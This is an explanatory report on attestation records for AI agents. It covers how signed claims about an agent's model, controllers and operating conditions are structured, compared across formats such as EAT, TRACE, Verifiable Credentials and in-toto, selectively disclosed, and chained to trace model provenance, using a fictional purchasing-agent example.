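# Attestation records for AI agents: what they state, who vouches for them and how to check them

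## What an attestation record is and who takes part in it

An attestation record is a signed, machine-readable set of claims about one AI agent at a stated time. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that plans a step, acts through software tools, checks the outcome and repeats until it finishes its task. The claims cover which model the agent runs and where that model came from, which people and firms can instruct, change or stop the agent, and the conditions it operates under. Anyone about to deal with the agent first reads the record, usually with software, and then decides how to treat the agent. Most formats written for agents are drafts from 2025 and 2026, so the field still consists largely of designs and small trials.

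Suppose a pump manufacturer's AI purchasing agent asks a supplier's ordering system to accept an order for bearings worth 40,000 euros, and no one at either company talks to anyone at the other. Four parties could change what the agent does. The manufacturer operates it and will have to pay for the order. A software firm built it by writing the program around the language model and choosing the agent's tools and standing instructions. A model provider trained the model, and a cloud host owns the machines that everything runs on. The supplier may have a contract with only one of these parties.

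The supplier wants to know whether the agent really acts for the manufacturer and whether it may spend this much. It also wants to know which model picks the quantities, and whether anyone has swapped or retrained that model since the last successful order. If the agent starts sending the same order every ten minutes, the supplier needs to know whom to call and whether that person can stop it. It also wants to know whether a human approves orders above a certain sum. The supplier can't establish any of this from the company name at the top of the order message, because any program can copy a name.

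*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a similar purchase, of a laptop, in which the buyer's agent and the merchant's agent verify each other's identity before either checks stock or pays. More generally, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that a company can inspect and correct every agent it runs itself but loses that power once its agents interact with those of other companies.

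### Digests, signatures and trust anchors

A digest is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is always 256 bits long, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is an invoice or the many gigabytes of numbers (the weights) that make up a large model. The same file always gives the same digest, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. The supplier can therefore compare 64 characters instead of entire models. A match shows only that the digests came from identical files. The model may still be bad, and a digest that somebody merely reports may belong to a file other than the one that is running.

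A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes its digest *H(m)* and combines this with the private key to get a signature *s*. Anyone with the public key can run a check on *m* and *s* that succeeds only if the private key produced *s* for exactly that message. If someone changes 40,000 to 400,000 in the message, the check fails. A false statement still passes if the key's holder signed it.

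Signatures are useful when the reader has reason to distrust the producer of a statement or the route it took. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation in which a monitor compares an agent's model, its tools and a digest of its instructions with approved values just before the model runs. The design leaves these checks unsigned because the measurement happens inside the same process and no separate, untrusted party produces it. The supplier does have reason for distrust, because everything it learns about the purchasing agent comes from somebody else's computers.

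A public key is only a number, so the supplier also has to find out whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. The signer, a certificate authority, also has a key, which may have its own certificate. This chain of certificates ends at a trust anchor, a key that the supplier has decided to accept without further proof and stores in its own settings. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the anchor as the key together with data that limits the kinds of information for which it is authoritative. A supplier could accept a chip maker's key for statements about chips and refuse it for statements about the manufacturer's budget.

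*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for relying on a document that identifies an AI system: the document is unaltered, the named author really wrote it, it belongs to the system in question, and the reader trusts the author. Signatures and certificates can verify the first two. On their own, they do not stop a fraudster from copying the manufacturer's genuine record and presenting it with a different agent, so the issuer must also bind the record to the running copy it describes. The supplier still has to decide whether to trust the author. Even an honest author can make mistakes, so the paper treats accuracy separately from verifiability.

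### From measurement to decision

The standard terms for the parties come from RFC 9334, an architecture by Birkholz and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which produces most of the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023, before the agent drafts. The document is informational and defines no message format. Most of its examples involve devices, such as a laptop requesting access to a company network or a bank's server that rejects transactions with a machine not known to be in a good state.

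The attester is the component that reports measurements of the system it belongs to. Inside it, an attesting environment measures a target environment. The design must keep the target from tampering with the attesting environment or using its signing key. When a computer starts, for example, code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program then measures the core of the operating system before starting it. For the purchasing agent, the attesting environment could be a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the cloud host's processor, which computes digests of the agent's program and the model's weights and signs them. The signed report is evidence, meaning material that nobody has judged yet.

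The verifier needs information from other parties to judge the evidence. The chip maker, as endorser, supplies an endorsement, which here is a certificate for the key that signed the report. Through it, the chip maker vouches that the private half of the key exists only inside one of its chips. The software firm and the model provider supply reference values, which are the digests that correct copies of the program and the weights should produce. The verifier checks the evidence against the endorsement and the reference values under a policy set by its owner, then states an attestation result. The relying party, here the supplier's ordering system, applies its own policy to that result and decides what to do about the order.

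The result can reach a supplier in two ways. In the passport model, the agent's side sends its evidence to a verifier before the agent approaches any supplier. The verifier uses the endorsement to check the signature, compares the digests with the reference values, and returns a signed result. The agent doesn't need to interpret this result. It keeps it and presents it with the order, much as a traveller shows a passport. The ordering system checks the verifier's signature against its trust anchors and the contents against its own policy, which might accept only certain models for orders above 10,000 euros. It treats the agent as non-compliant until all these steps succeed. The process can fail because the verifier finds a mismatch, the result does not satisfy the supplier, or the verifier is offline.

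In the background-check model, the agent sends its raw evidence along with the order. The ordering system forwards the evidence, without reading it, to a verifier that the supplier trusts, as an employer might ask a university to confirm a degree. The verifier does the same work as before and returns the result to the supplier.

The passport route lets the manufacturer reuse one result with many suppliers, so none of them has to call a verifier while an order waits. However, each supplier must already trust the verifier that the manufacturer used and accept a result that may be some hours old. With the background check, the supplier picks the verifier and can have the evidence judged immediately, but the supplier receives the evidence, which may reveal details of the manufacturer's systems that the manufacturer would rather keep private. A supplier can also combine the two routes by running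 a background check and handing the result back to the agent for use elsewhere.

The supplier may judge the evidence itself, since one machine can act as both verifier and relying party. But evidence is often complex and specific to one make of chip. In a 2026 draft on reference values, listed among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, the working group calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise it. A separate verifier also shortens the supplier's list of trust anchors, which then needs to include the verifier's key but not the keys of every chip maker and software firm.

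Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a small version of this sequence on an emulated Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that keeps measurements of the software a computer loads. Sokolov put a stand-in for the model's digest into one of the chip's registers and had the emulated chip sign its registers together with a fresh random value and the digest of an agent's recorded action. A simplified verifier accepted the good state and reported a mismatch after Sokolov changed the model's digest. It also rejected an old report replayed against a new challenge and a forged action attached to a genuine report. The experiment used no physical chip or real model file, so it shows that the messages fit together but not how well the scheme would resist an attacker who controls the machine.

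An attestation record covers more than the verifier's result. No chip can measure who in the manufacturer's purchasing department may switch the agent off, so the manufacturer has to state that itself. A record for the purchasing agent might combine measured digests with such statements, and its issuer is the party whose key signs the whole record. Terms also differ between documents. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), an individual IETF draft, reserves "evidence" for things that anyone can verify without trusting their producer, whereas RFC 9334 uses the word for information that a verifier has yet to assess.

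### Tokens, logs, model cards and audit reports

An attestation record is easy to confuse with several other documents that companies already exchange about software and AI systems. The table shows what the supplier could learn from each.

| Document | The supplier's question | Usual author | Time it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation record | Which agent is this, who controls it, and under what conditions does it run? | The operator, a verifier or another issuer | A stated moment, until the record expires |
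| Access token | May the agent place this order for the manufacturer? | The manufacturer's authorization server | Until the permission lapses |
| Action log | What has the agent done? | The agent's own software, or a gateway it passes through | A past run |
| Model card | How did the provider train and test this model, and for what use? | The model provider | The model's release |
| Audit report | Did a particular claim hold up against the records? | An auditor | A past period |

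Access tokens are the closest equivalent to attestation records in daily use. In OAuth, the widely used system for delegating permissions, an authorization server grants a permission and a token carries it. If the software firm replaced the agent's model overnight, the manufacturer's token would still work the next morning, because it covers the permission and not the software that uses it. Many organisations have weaker controls than this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9 per cent treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys. The rules for tokens are also still changing. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scheme for agents that an IETF working group adopted and then, in September 2026, replaced with its own draft. A supplier has reason to ask for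 both an attestation record and a token, since an unaltered model on a genuine chip may still have no authority to spend the manufacturer's money.

Action logs matter mostly after something has gone wrong. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) drafted a signed format for these logs that holds messages, tool calls and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the record of a run is needed to show what an agent did, because a configuration can show only what it could do. However, Sokolov points out that a log can be complete and correctly signed even when the model running was not the declared one, because the software under suspicion wrote every field.

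A model card describes a model in general and is the same for every customer. Otsuka and colleagues call it a disclosure, not a credential, because nothing in it ties the description to the copy of the model that a given company runs. Cards also become outdated. Chan and colleagues observed in April 2024 that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card.

An audit report involves human judgement over a period of time. Zhao and colleagues hold that an auditor can only test a claim that specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. "Our agent is safe" gives none of these details, so an auditor could not test it. An auditor could test the claim that "Every order above 10,000 euros in March had a named person's prior approval", and a single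 authenticated order without that approval would contradict it. An attestation record could cite an audit report as support for one of its claims, but it could not replace the audit.

### Where the idea comes from

Attestation records build on trusted computing, the effort to let one machine check what software another has loaded. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, specified the Trusted Platform Module for this purpose. Linux later gained a way to measure files as they load, and the Keylime system continuously compares signed reports from many machines with reference values. Sokolov presents attestation for agents as a new combination of these parts and claims no new mechanism. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, which the IETF published in 2025, defines a standard container for attestation claims, typically about smartphones and network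 equipment.

In software publishing, build systems began to sign statements about their inputs and outputs so that customers could check that a package is the one the publisher built, from the source code the publisher names. The IETF's work on supply chains adds public registers that keep a lasting record of such statements. The IETF's draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (May 2026) reuses these registers and the roles from RFC 9334 for records about agents.

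*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) was influential in arguing that AI in particular needs checkable statements. Many AI developers had by then published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether a company followed them. The paper called for verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be judged from evidence and arguments. It proposed ways to support such claims, including third-party audits, audit trails and secure hardware. The paper dealt with the conduct of developers, whereas a supplier that receives an order from an AI agent has a narrower concern with that particular agent.

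In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed IDs for instances of AI systems, where an instance is roughly one user's session with one system. They modeled the ID on an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to find that aircraft's maintenance history. Each ID holds an identifier and attributes such as a system card, past incidents, or links to the instances that created it. They recommended only limited experiments with IDs, named large financial transactions among the settings where IDs seemed most warranted, and thought that services should still admit agents without one. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) adapts the IETF's token to agents. As of February 2026, it was an individual draft that no IETF working group had adopted.

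## The fields a record needs

No standard specifies which fields an attestation record for an AI agent must have, and existing formats differ. But most of the fields can be worked out from the ways the bearings order could go wrong. For example, the supplier might rely on statements about a test version of the agent, or mistake someone's recollection for a measurement.

| Field | Content | What goes wrong without it |
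|---|---|---|
| Format version | The name and version of the rules for reading the record | The supplier's software misreads a field, for example taking cents for euros |
| Record identifier | A value that no other record shares | Nobody can withdraw or dispute this record in particular |
| Subject | The agent and, where it matters, the running copy | A true statement about one copy passes for a statement about another |
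| Subject's key | A public key whose private half the running copy holds | A fraudster presents a copied record with a different agent |
| Issuer | The party whose key signs the record | The supplier doesn't know which trust anchor applies or whom to hold responsible |
| Claims | Statements about the model, control and conditions | The supplier has a valid signature and nothing to base a decision on |
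| Basis of each claim | Who observed the fact, how and when | A typed-in contact address looks as solid as a measured digest |
| Scope | The deployment and uses that the record is meant for | The supplier relies on a record made for a trial system |
| Issue time | When the issuer signed | The supplier can't tell which of two conflicting records is newer |
| Expiry | When the record stops counting | A record from last year still passes |
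| Status address | Where to ask whether the issuer has withdrawn the record | A record stays usable after someone steals the agent's key |
| Evidence references | Locations and digests of supporting documents | The supplier has to take the issuer's word for everything |
| Signature | The result of signing all the other fields | Anyone who handles the record on the way can edit it |

When the order arrives, the supplier sends the agent a nonce (a fresh random value), and the agent signs it with the private half of the subject's key. A fraudster who has copied the record but not the private key can't produce that signature. But if the manufacturer installs the same private key in ten copies of the agent, the record fits all ten, and the supplier can't tell which copy it is dealing with.

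Scope limits what the supplier should use the record for. It is easy to confuse with the conditions an agent runs under, which are claims about the agent and can be false. If the supplier used a purchasing record to justify giving the agent access to its engineering drawings, that use would exceed the record's scope even if every claim in the record were true.

Expiry and the status address also overlap, so an issuer whose records last only a few minutes may be able to leave out the address.

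### A record for the purchasing agent

In the example record below, the format, companies and model are fictional, and the digests, keys and signature are shortened. The manufacturer is pumps.example, the software firm is agentsoft.example, the model provider is models.example and the cloud host is cloud.example.

```json
{
  "format": "example-agent-record/1.0",
  "record_id": "urn:uuid:6b0c2f4e-51d7-4a9e-9c38-2f7d1e8a4b10",
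  "subject": {
    "agent": "pumps.example/purchasing-agent",
    "instance": "run-0417",
    "public_key": "ed25519:mK3v..."
  },
  "issuer": "pumps.example",
  "issued_at": "2026-12-01T08:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-01T20:00:00Z",
  "status_address": "status.pumps.example/list-7/4182",
  "scope": {
    "deployment": "production",
    "use": "purchase orders for machine parts"
  },
  "claims": [
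    {
      "id": "model-weights",
      "kind": "lineage",
      "value": { "model": "quill-2-purchasing", "digest": "sha256:91c7..." },
      "basis": {
        "observer": "trusted execution environment at cloud.example",
        "method": "measured",
        "observed_at": "2026-12-01T07:52:10Z",
        "evidence": ["E1"]
      }
    },
    {
      "id": "parent-model",
      "kind": "lineage",
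      "value": { "fine_tuned_from": "quill-2", "digest": "sha256:0be4..." },
      "basis": {
        "observer": "models.example",
        "method": "stated",
        "observed_at": "2026-09-14T10:30:00Z",
        "evidence": ["E2"]
      }
    },
    {
      "id": "who-may-stop",
      "kind": "control",
      "value": {
        "role": "purchasing duty manager",
        "contact": "stop-desk@pumps.example"
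      },
      "basis": {
        "observer": "pumps.example",
        "method": "stated",
        "observed_at": "2026-12-01T08:00:00Z",
        "evidence": []
      }
    },
    {
      "id": "who-may-alter",
      "kind": "control",
      "value": {
        "party": "agentsoft.example",
        "may_alter": ["tools", "standing instructions"]
      },
      "basis": {
        "observer": "pumps.example",
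        "method": "stated",
        "observed_at": "2026-12-01T08:00:00Z",
        "evidence": []
      }
    },
    {
      "id": "policy-file",
      "kind": "conditions",
      "value": { "digest": "sha256:d20a..." },
      "basis": {
        "observer": "trusted execution environment at cloud.example",
        "method": "measured",
        "observed_at": "2026-12-01T07:52:10Z",
        "evidence": ["E1"]
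      }
    },
    {
      "id": "human-approval",
      "kind": "conditions",
      "value": { "required_above_eur": 10000, "approver": "named person" },
      "basis": {
        "observer": "auditor.example",
        "method": "audited",
        "observed_at": "2026-10-16T15:00:00Z",
        "evidence": ["E3"]
      }
    }
  ],
  "evidence": [
    {
      "id": "E1",
      "type": "attestation result",
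      "author": "verifier.example",
      "location": "verifier.example/results/88213",
      "digest": "sha256:77fa..."
    },
    {
      "id": "E2",
      "type": "signed statement of origin",
      "author": "models.example",
      "location": "models.example/statements/quill-2-purchasing",
      "digest": "sha256:4c19..."
    },
    {
      "id": "E3",
      "type": "audit report",
      "author": "auditor.example",
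      "location": "auditor.example/reports/2026-311",
      "digest": "sha256:e5b3..."
    }
  ],
  "signature": {
    "algorithm": "Ed25519",
    "key_id": "pumps.example/records-2026",
    "value": "Yt8w..."
  }
}
```

One signature covers all six claims, but they deserve very different amounts of trust. A processor measured the weights eight minutes before the manufacturer issued the record. An auditor examined the approval rule in October, so that claim is more than six weeks old and the manufacturer could have dropped the rule since. Only the manufacturer vouches for the duty manager, although the supplier can write to the address and see who answers.

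A single label for the whole record would hide these differences. IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), an Internet-Draft, describes such a label for registered agents, with values including "log-anchored" and "org-asserted", alongside a trust score between 0 and 1. If the manufacturer labelled the example record by its weakest claim, the supplier would undervalue the measured digest, and if it chose the strongest, the supplier would trust the contact address too much. Giving a basis for each claim also lets the supplier discard some claims and keep the rest. For example, if the chip maker withdrew the key behind E1, the two measured claims would lose their support but the other four would be unaffected.

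The basis is also a statement by the issuer. A dishonest manufacturer could write "measured" beside an invented digest, so the supplier should check the evidence the entry cites. The verifier signed E1, and the manufacturer can't forge that signature. If the evidence list is empty, the claim is a self-assertion, whatever is entered under "method".

### Serialising and signing

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but the same JSON content can be written in many ways. Most programs treat `{"limit": 10000, "currency": "EUR"}` and `{"currency":"EUR","limit":1e4}` as equivalent. Their digests differ, so a server that just reformatted the record before passing it to the supplier would invalidate the signature.

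One remedy is canonical JSON, which RFC 8785 defines. It allows no spaces between elements, puts the names in a fixed order and permits only one way of writing each number and string. To sign the example, the manufacturer leaves out the `value` inside `signature`, puts everything else into canonical form, signs the resulting bytes and inserts the result as `value`. The algorithm and the key's name stay in the signed part so that nobody can change them unnoticed. The supplier's software also leaves out `value`, puts the rest into canonical form and checks the signature against the resulting bytes. It should also reject a record in which a name occurs twice in the same object. Some programs keep the first entry and others the last, so two parties could read different limits in the same signed record.

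The other remedy is to sign a fixed sequence of bytes and send exactly those bytes. To make a JSON Web Token (JWT), the signer encodes a header and the JSON body as text, joins them with a full stop and appends a signature over the joined text. The recipient checks the signature before interpreting the contents. Small devices often use CBOR, a binary format similar to JSON, and the CBOR Web Token (CWT), which replaces names with integers to save space. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, written for data-centre hardware, uses a CWT inside COSE_Sign1, a standard wrapper for a body with a single signature.

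### Four existing formats

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), defined in RFC 9711, is a JWT or CWT with extra claims for attestation, so it can use their existing claims for issuer, identifier, issue time and expiry. A profile states which claims a particular application uses. Version 01 of the agent profile by Messous and colleagues had an expiry date of 27 August 2026.

The profile adds a model identifier, a digest of the weights and architecture, an owner, a list of capabilities and a list of interfaces the agent may call. Another claim holds a digest of the policy for what input the agent may work with, and another states how long the agent keeps data. Each digest comes with a number that identifies the algorithm used to produce it, so the format can adopt new algorithms without new claims. The draft gets some of these numbers wrong. It uses -44 for SHA-384, but the public registry it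 cites assigns -44 to SHA-512 and -43 to SHA-384. A verifier that followed the registry would compute a different digest and reject a correct model.

Messous and colleagues present the profile's claims as measurable and cryptographically verifiable. A processor can compute the digest of the weights as the model loads. But it can't measure `dp-epsilon`, which describes how strongly the training process limited the influence of any one person's data, because the training has already happened. It can't measure the owner's identity either. The profile has no field to distinguish claims a processor can measure from those it can't.

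TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) mainly describes what happened while an agent was working. AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026) introduced version 0.1 as a developer preview in June 2026. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would govern the format. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, contributed the format after developing it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work. The foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks, but automated builds also download packages, so the figure doesn't measure how many organisations use TRACE. Poireault (2026) explains in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* that the format combines existing standards, with EAT as the container and the roles from RFC 9334.

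According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), the cMCP program produces TRACE records by standing between an agent and its tools, checking each tool call against written rules, and signing a record in canonical JSON at the end of a session. If cMCP runs in a TEE, a hardware report backs the record. In software mode, the record has only a signature. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026), by Siddique of OPAQUE, states that a record currently covers only the tools called, the decision on each call and the set of rules loaded. As of July 2026, attestation of the tool servers was planned but not yet done, and the developers were still building the link to a public log, but they had successfully tested their verifiers on genuine reports from AMD and Intel hardware.

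The example record that AgenTrust published in June shows why a basis field would help. It lists a Claude model from Anthropic and a digest of the model's weights. Anthropic doesn't release those weights, and the gateway measures only its own code, rules and configuration, so the digest must come from another source, which the example doesn't identify.

That record has an issue time but no expiry, and no field for who may stop the agent. The gateway's June documentation, *cMCP* (2026), sets a default window of 24 hours in which the hardware attestation counts as fresh, and the later version lets whoever checks a record choose a maximum age. The example's issue time converts to 23 June 2025, while the log address in the same record is dated 23 June 2026, so the example would fail any such check. This is presumably a slip in a sample, but a checker should catch errors like it. By October the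 documentation used a version 0.2 identifier under a different domain name, so software that accepted only the old identifier would reject newer records.

Verifiable Credentials 2.0 is a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) completed in May 2025 for documents such as diplomas and licences. An issuer signs claims about a subject, and a holder keeps the credential and presents it to others. The W3C uses "verifier" for the recipient, which this report calls the relying party. The standard requires an issuer and a subject section but does not define the vocabulary of the claims, so an industry would first have to agree on terms for model digests or stopping an agent.

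The in-toto format comes from software publishing. An in-toto Statement identifies one or more files by digest and adds a "predicate", a block of claims whose layout depends on the stated predicate type. TRACE's own software package has a Statement. It appears in the package index entry for AgenTrust's release 0.1.1 and ties the file's SHA-256 digest to the code repository and the automated workflow that published the file.

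| Field | EAT with the agent profile | TRACE v0.1, June example | Verifiable Credentials 2.0 | in-toto Statement v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format version | `eat_profile` | `eat_profile` | `@context` and `type` | `_type` and `predicateType` |
| Record identifier | `jti` or `cti` | Only inside the log address | `id` | None |
| Subject | `sub`, `ueid` or a submodule name | `subject` | `credentialSubject` | File digests |
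| Subject's key | `cnf` | `cnf`, which in cMCP is the gateway's key | Through the subject's identifier | None |
| Issuer | `iss` | None shown, though it names a verifier | `issuer` | Known only from the signing key |
| Model claims | Identifier, digests, training data | Name, version, digest | Open | Open |
| Control claims | Owner | None shown | Open | Open |
| Condition claims | Input policy, capabilities, interfaces, data retention | Rules, hardware, data class, tool calls | Open | Open |
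| Basis of each claim | None | None, one appraisal for the whole record | None, `evidence` covers the whole credential | None |
| Scope | `aud` and `intuse` | None shown | `termsOfUse` | None |
| Issue time | `iat` | `iat` | `validFrom`, the start of validity | None |
| Expiry | `exp` | None shown | `validUntil` | None |
| Status address | None in RFC 9711 | None shown | `credentialStatus` | None |
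| Evidence references | `manifests`, `ai-sbom-ref` | Digests, reference values, log address | `evidence` | Open |
| Signature | JWT or COSE | Ed25519 in cMCP | Embedded or in a wrapper | In a separate envelope |

Many of the fields in the table are optional. The worked example at the end of the draft by Messous and colleagues has a nonce but no profile identifier, issuer, issue time or expiry, although the underlying token has fields for all four. In-toto has the most gaps because a Statement describes files, which never change once they have a digest. A running agent can change, so in-toto is better suited to supplying evidence such as E2 than to being the whole record. EAT is the best fit for measured claims, and Verifiable Credentials for companies' statements about responsibility and control.

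None of the four has a field for the basis of each claim. An issuer can partly get round this by splitting the record into separate credentials, each signed by the party that knows the fact. The manufacturer would sign the credential about stopping the agent, and the auditor would sign the one about approvals. The signature then shows who vouches for the claim, but not how they found out. The supplier would also have to make sure all the credentials concern the same running agent.

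### Agents with several models and owners

The purchasing agent might use a large model to plan its orders and a small one to read scanned catalogues. A record with room for only one digest can't identify both models. EAT handles this with `submods`, a claim that contains further sets of claims, each of which can contain its own nested sets. An inner set can rely on the outer signature, be a complete token with its own signature, or appear only as a digest while its contents are sent separately.

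Messous and colleagues use the same device for a platform that hosts several agents and for systems whose layers have different owners. When the owners differ, each layer can have its own signer.

| Layer | Who signs | What ties it to the layers around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware platform | A key built into the platform | The verifier's trust anchor for the chip maker |
| Protected runtime | The platform's owner, here the cloud host | The hardware report includes a measurement of the runtime |
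| Agent | The operator, here the manufacturer, with a key that the platform's owner endorses | The runtime's launch measurement includes the agent's code and configuration |
| Each model | The model's provider | The agent's runtime checks the provider's signature before loading the model |

At the agent layer, the draft calls for a trusted parent to report the model's digest, so that the agent doesn't vouch for itself. Yet its diagram puts this digest in the layer that the operator signs. If the operator can use its key outside the protected runtime, it can sign any digest. The verifier therefore has to compare the digest with what the hardware measured and can't rely on the operator's signature alone.

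The model layer needs a similar comparison. A provider may sign one statement about a model and give it to every customer, so anyone can copy a genuine statement into a record for an agent that runs something else. The statement helps only if the digest it gives matches the one measured on the machine. If the agent reaches the model through a provider's online service, the manufacturer has no weights to measure, so the draft recommends an identifier that the verifier can match against the provider's endorsement. A match shows that the provider offers such a model, but not that the model answered the agent's requests.

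In the draft, a lead verifier checks the outer signature and passes each inner layer to a specialist verifier with the right trust anchors. If any layer fails, the lead verifier must reject the whole record unless the deployment's policy allows partial trust. For example, a supplier might tolerate a failed check on the catalogue reader but still refuse any order whose planning model doesn't match.

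### Showing some claims and withholding others

A supplier that sees the full record learns details the manufacturer may want to keep private, such as which model it uses or the order value above which a human reviews the purchase. The supplier could then price its offers just below that threshold. Selective disclosure lets the agent show some claims and withhold others without invalidating the issuer's signature.

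SD-JWT, an IETF format, does this with digests. For each claim that the agent may later withhold, the issuer picks a random value called a salt and computes, in essence,

*d = H(salt, name, value)*

where *H* is a function such as SHA-256. The signed record contains only the digests *d*. The issuer gives the salts, names and values to the agent separately, and the agent passes on the ones it wants to show. The supplier checks the signature, recomputes the digest of each claim it receives and looks for that digest in the record. The salt prevents guessing. If the approval threshold is a whole number of thousands below a million, there are only 999 candidates, and a seller could hash them all in well under a second. A random salt of 128 bits makes this hopeless.

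The extra computation is negligible. The bigger drawback for the supplier is that it can't see the rest of the record. It may see that the record contains six digests and that the agent has opened four, but it can't tell whether the other two hide a trade secret or an unfavourable audit. It therefore needs a list of required claims for each kind of order and must treat a missing one as a failure. If every supplier requires every claim, the manufacturer gains no privacy.

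The issuer also has to decide which fields the agent can't withhold. These should include the expiry, the status address, the scope and the subject's key, because the supplier can't safely use the rest of the record without them. The issuer should also put each claim and its basis under a single digest, so that the agent can't show that a human approves large orders while hiding that the auditor last checked this in October.

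The claims an agent shows can reveal facts it withholds. If the agent hides the model's name but shows the digest of its weights, the supplier can compare the digest with those of published models. Opening E1 could also reveal the name. TRACE avoids part of the problem by including less in the record. The June example contains a digest and a count of three instead of the log of tool calls. Later versions of cMCP add an entry for each call with the tool's name, the class of data and the decision. In a dispute, the manufacturer can hand over the full log for the other side to check against the digest.

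Two suppliers that compare the SD-JWT records they received can tell that they have the same record, even if the agent showed them different claims, because the signature and digests are identical. They would learn that the manufacturer is asking both of them for bearings. To prevent this, the issuer can supply a batch of records with new salts and keys, and the agent can use each record once. Alternatively, with BBS signatures, the holder derives a fresh proof for each recipient from one signed record, so the proofs themselves share no signature. The supplier then needs software that supports BBS, which far fewer products do than support ordinary signatures.

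## Claims about which model it is and where it came from

The example record states the digest of the weights that the agent runs and the parent model from which the provider made them. The supplier can check the digest with a single comparison. Checking the parent takes much more work, because a digest doesn't show which model the weights came from.

### What a digest of the weights proves

If the digest measured on the cloud host's machine equals the one that the provider published for quill-2-purchasing, the machine holds exactly those bytes. The supplier can also use a digest to check whether anyone has swapped or retrained the model since the last successful order, even without knowing anything else about the model. A match doesn't settle how the agent will behave because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, two deployments of the same weights can act differently.

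A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the supplier can't tell a harmless conversion from a completely different model by the digests alone. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, shifts many of the weights slightly. Compression to 4 bits replaces each weight with one of 16 levels. Either operation produces a digest with no resemblance to the old one. So does saving the same numbers in a different file format, although the model's answers stay the same.

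For the same reason, a list of forbidden digests can't keep a model out. Anyone can get a banned model past the list by changing one weight in its last decimal place.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on the use of Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) in American products. Smalley (2026) writes in The Record article *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and want to bar such models from federal contract work. In the report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairs warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

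Cursor is their clearest case. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the finding that Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. The chairs are arguing for a policy, and they call their three companies illustrative. Buyers who don't share the chairs' view of China may still want to know which base model a product uses, since a hidden flaw in a base model can carry over to every product built on it.

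### A chain of signed statements

To remedy this, whoever changes a model can sign a statement that gives the digests of all the inputs, the operation, the digest of the output, and the signer's identity. When the output in one statement is an input in the next, the statements form a chain.

Suppose the software firm compresses quill-2-purchasing from 16 bits per weight to 4, so that it fits on a cheaper machine. The new file is about a quarter of the size and has a new digest, 5ac9. The full chain then looks like this, with shortened digests:

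| Statement | Inputs | Operation | Output | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | None listed | Publish the base model quill-2 | 0be4 | models.example |
| Fine-tuning | 0be4, training examples 3f6a, training program b812 | Train further on purchasing tasks | 91c7 | models.example |
| Compression | 91c7, conversion program e07d | Round the weights to 4 bits | 5ac9 | agentsoft.example |
| Deployment | 5ac9 | Load the weights for run-0417 | The running copy's public key | verifier.example, from a hardware measurement |

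The supplier's software works backwards from the running copy. The deployment statement ties the copy's key to 5ac9, so the software looks for a statement with 5ac9 as its output, checks the signature, and checks that the supplier accepts agentsoft.example as a signer of compressions. That statement's input is 91c7, so the software repeats the search for 91c7 and then for 0be4. The search for 0be4 finds the release statement, which is signed with a key that the supplier holds as a trust anchor.

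Without the compression statement, the supplier still knows that the agent runs 5ac9 and that the provider made 91c7 from quill-2, but nothing connects the two facts. The supplier can't conclude that the agent runs a version of quill-2-purchasing, so it can't rely on the provider's safety tests or licence terms for that model. If someone discovers a flaw in quill-2, the supplier won't know whether the purchasing agent has it.

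Someone who has 91c7 and the conversion program may be able to fill this gap without a signature. Simple rounding gives the same result every time, so they can repeat it and check whether it produces 5ac9. A missing fine-tuning statement is harder to replace, because training on graphics processors rarely produces the same bits twice. Without that statement, the supplier would know that 5ac9 came from 91c7, but 91c7 could have come from any base model. Without the deployment statement, the chain would describe an archived file that the agent may never have loaded.

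Even a complete chain can contain a lie, because the software firm could compress a different model and sign a statement naming 91c7 as the input.

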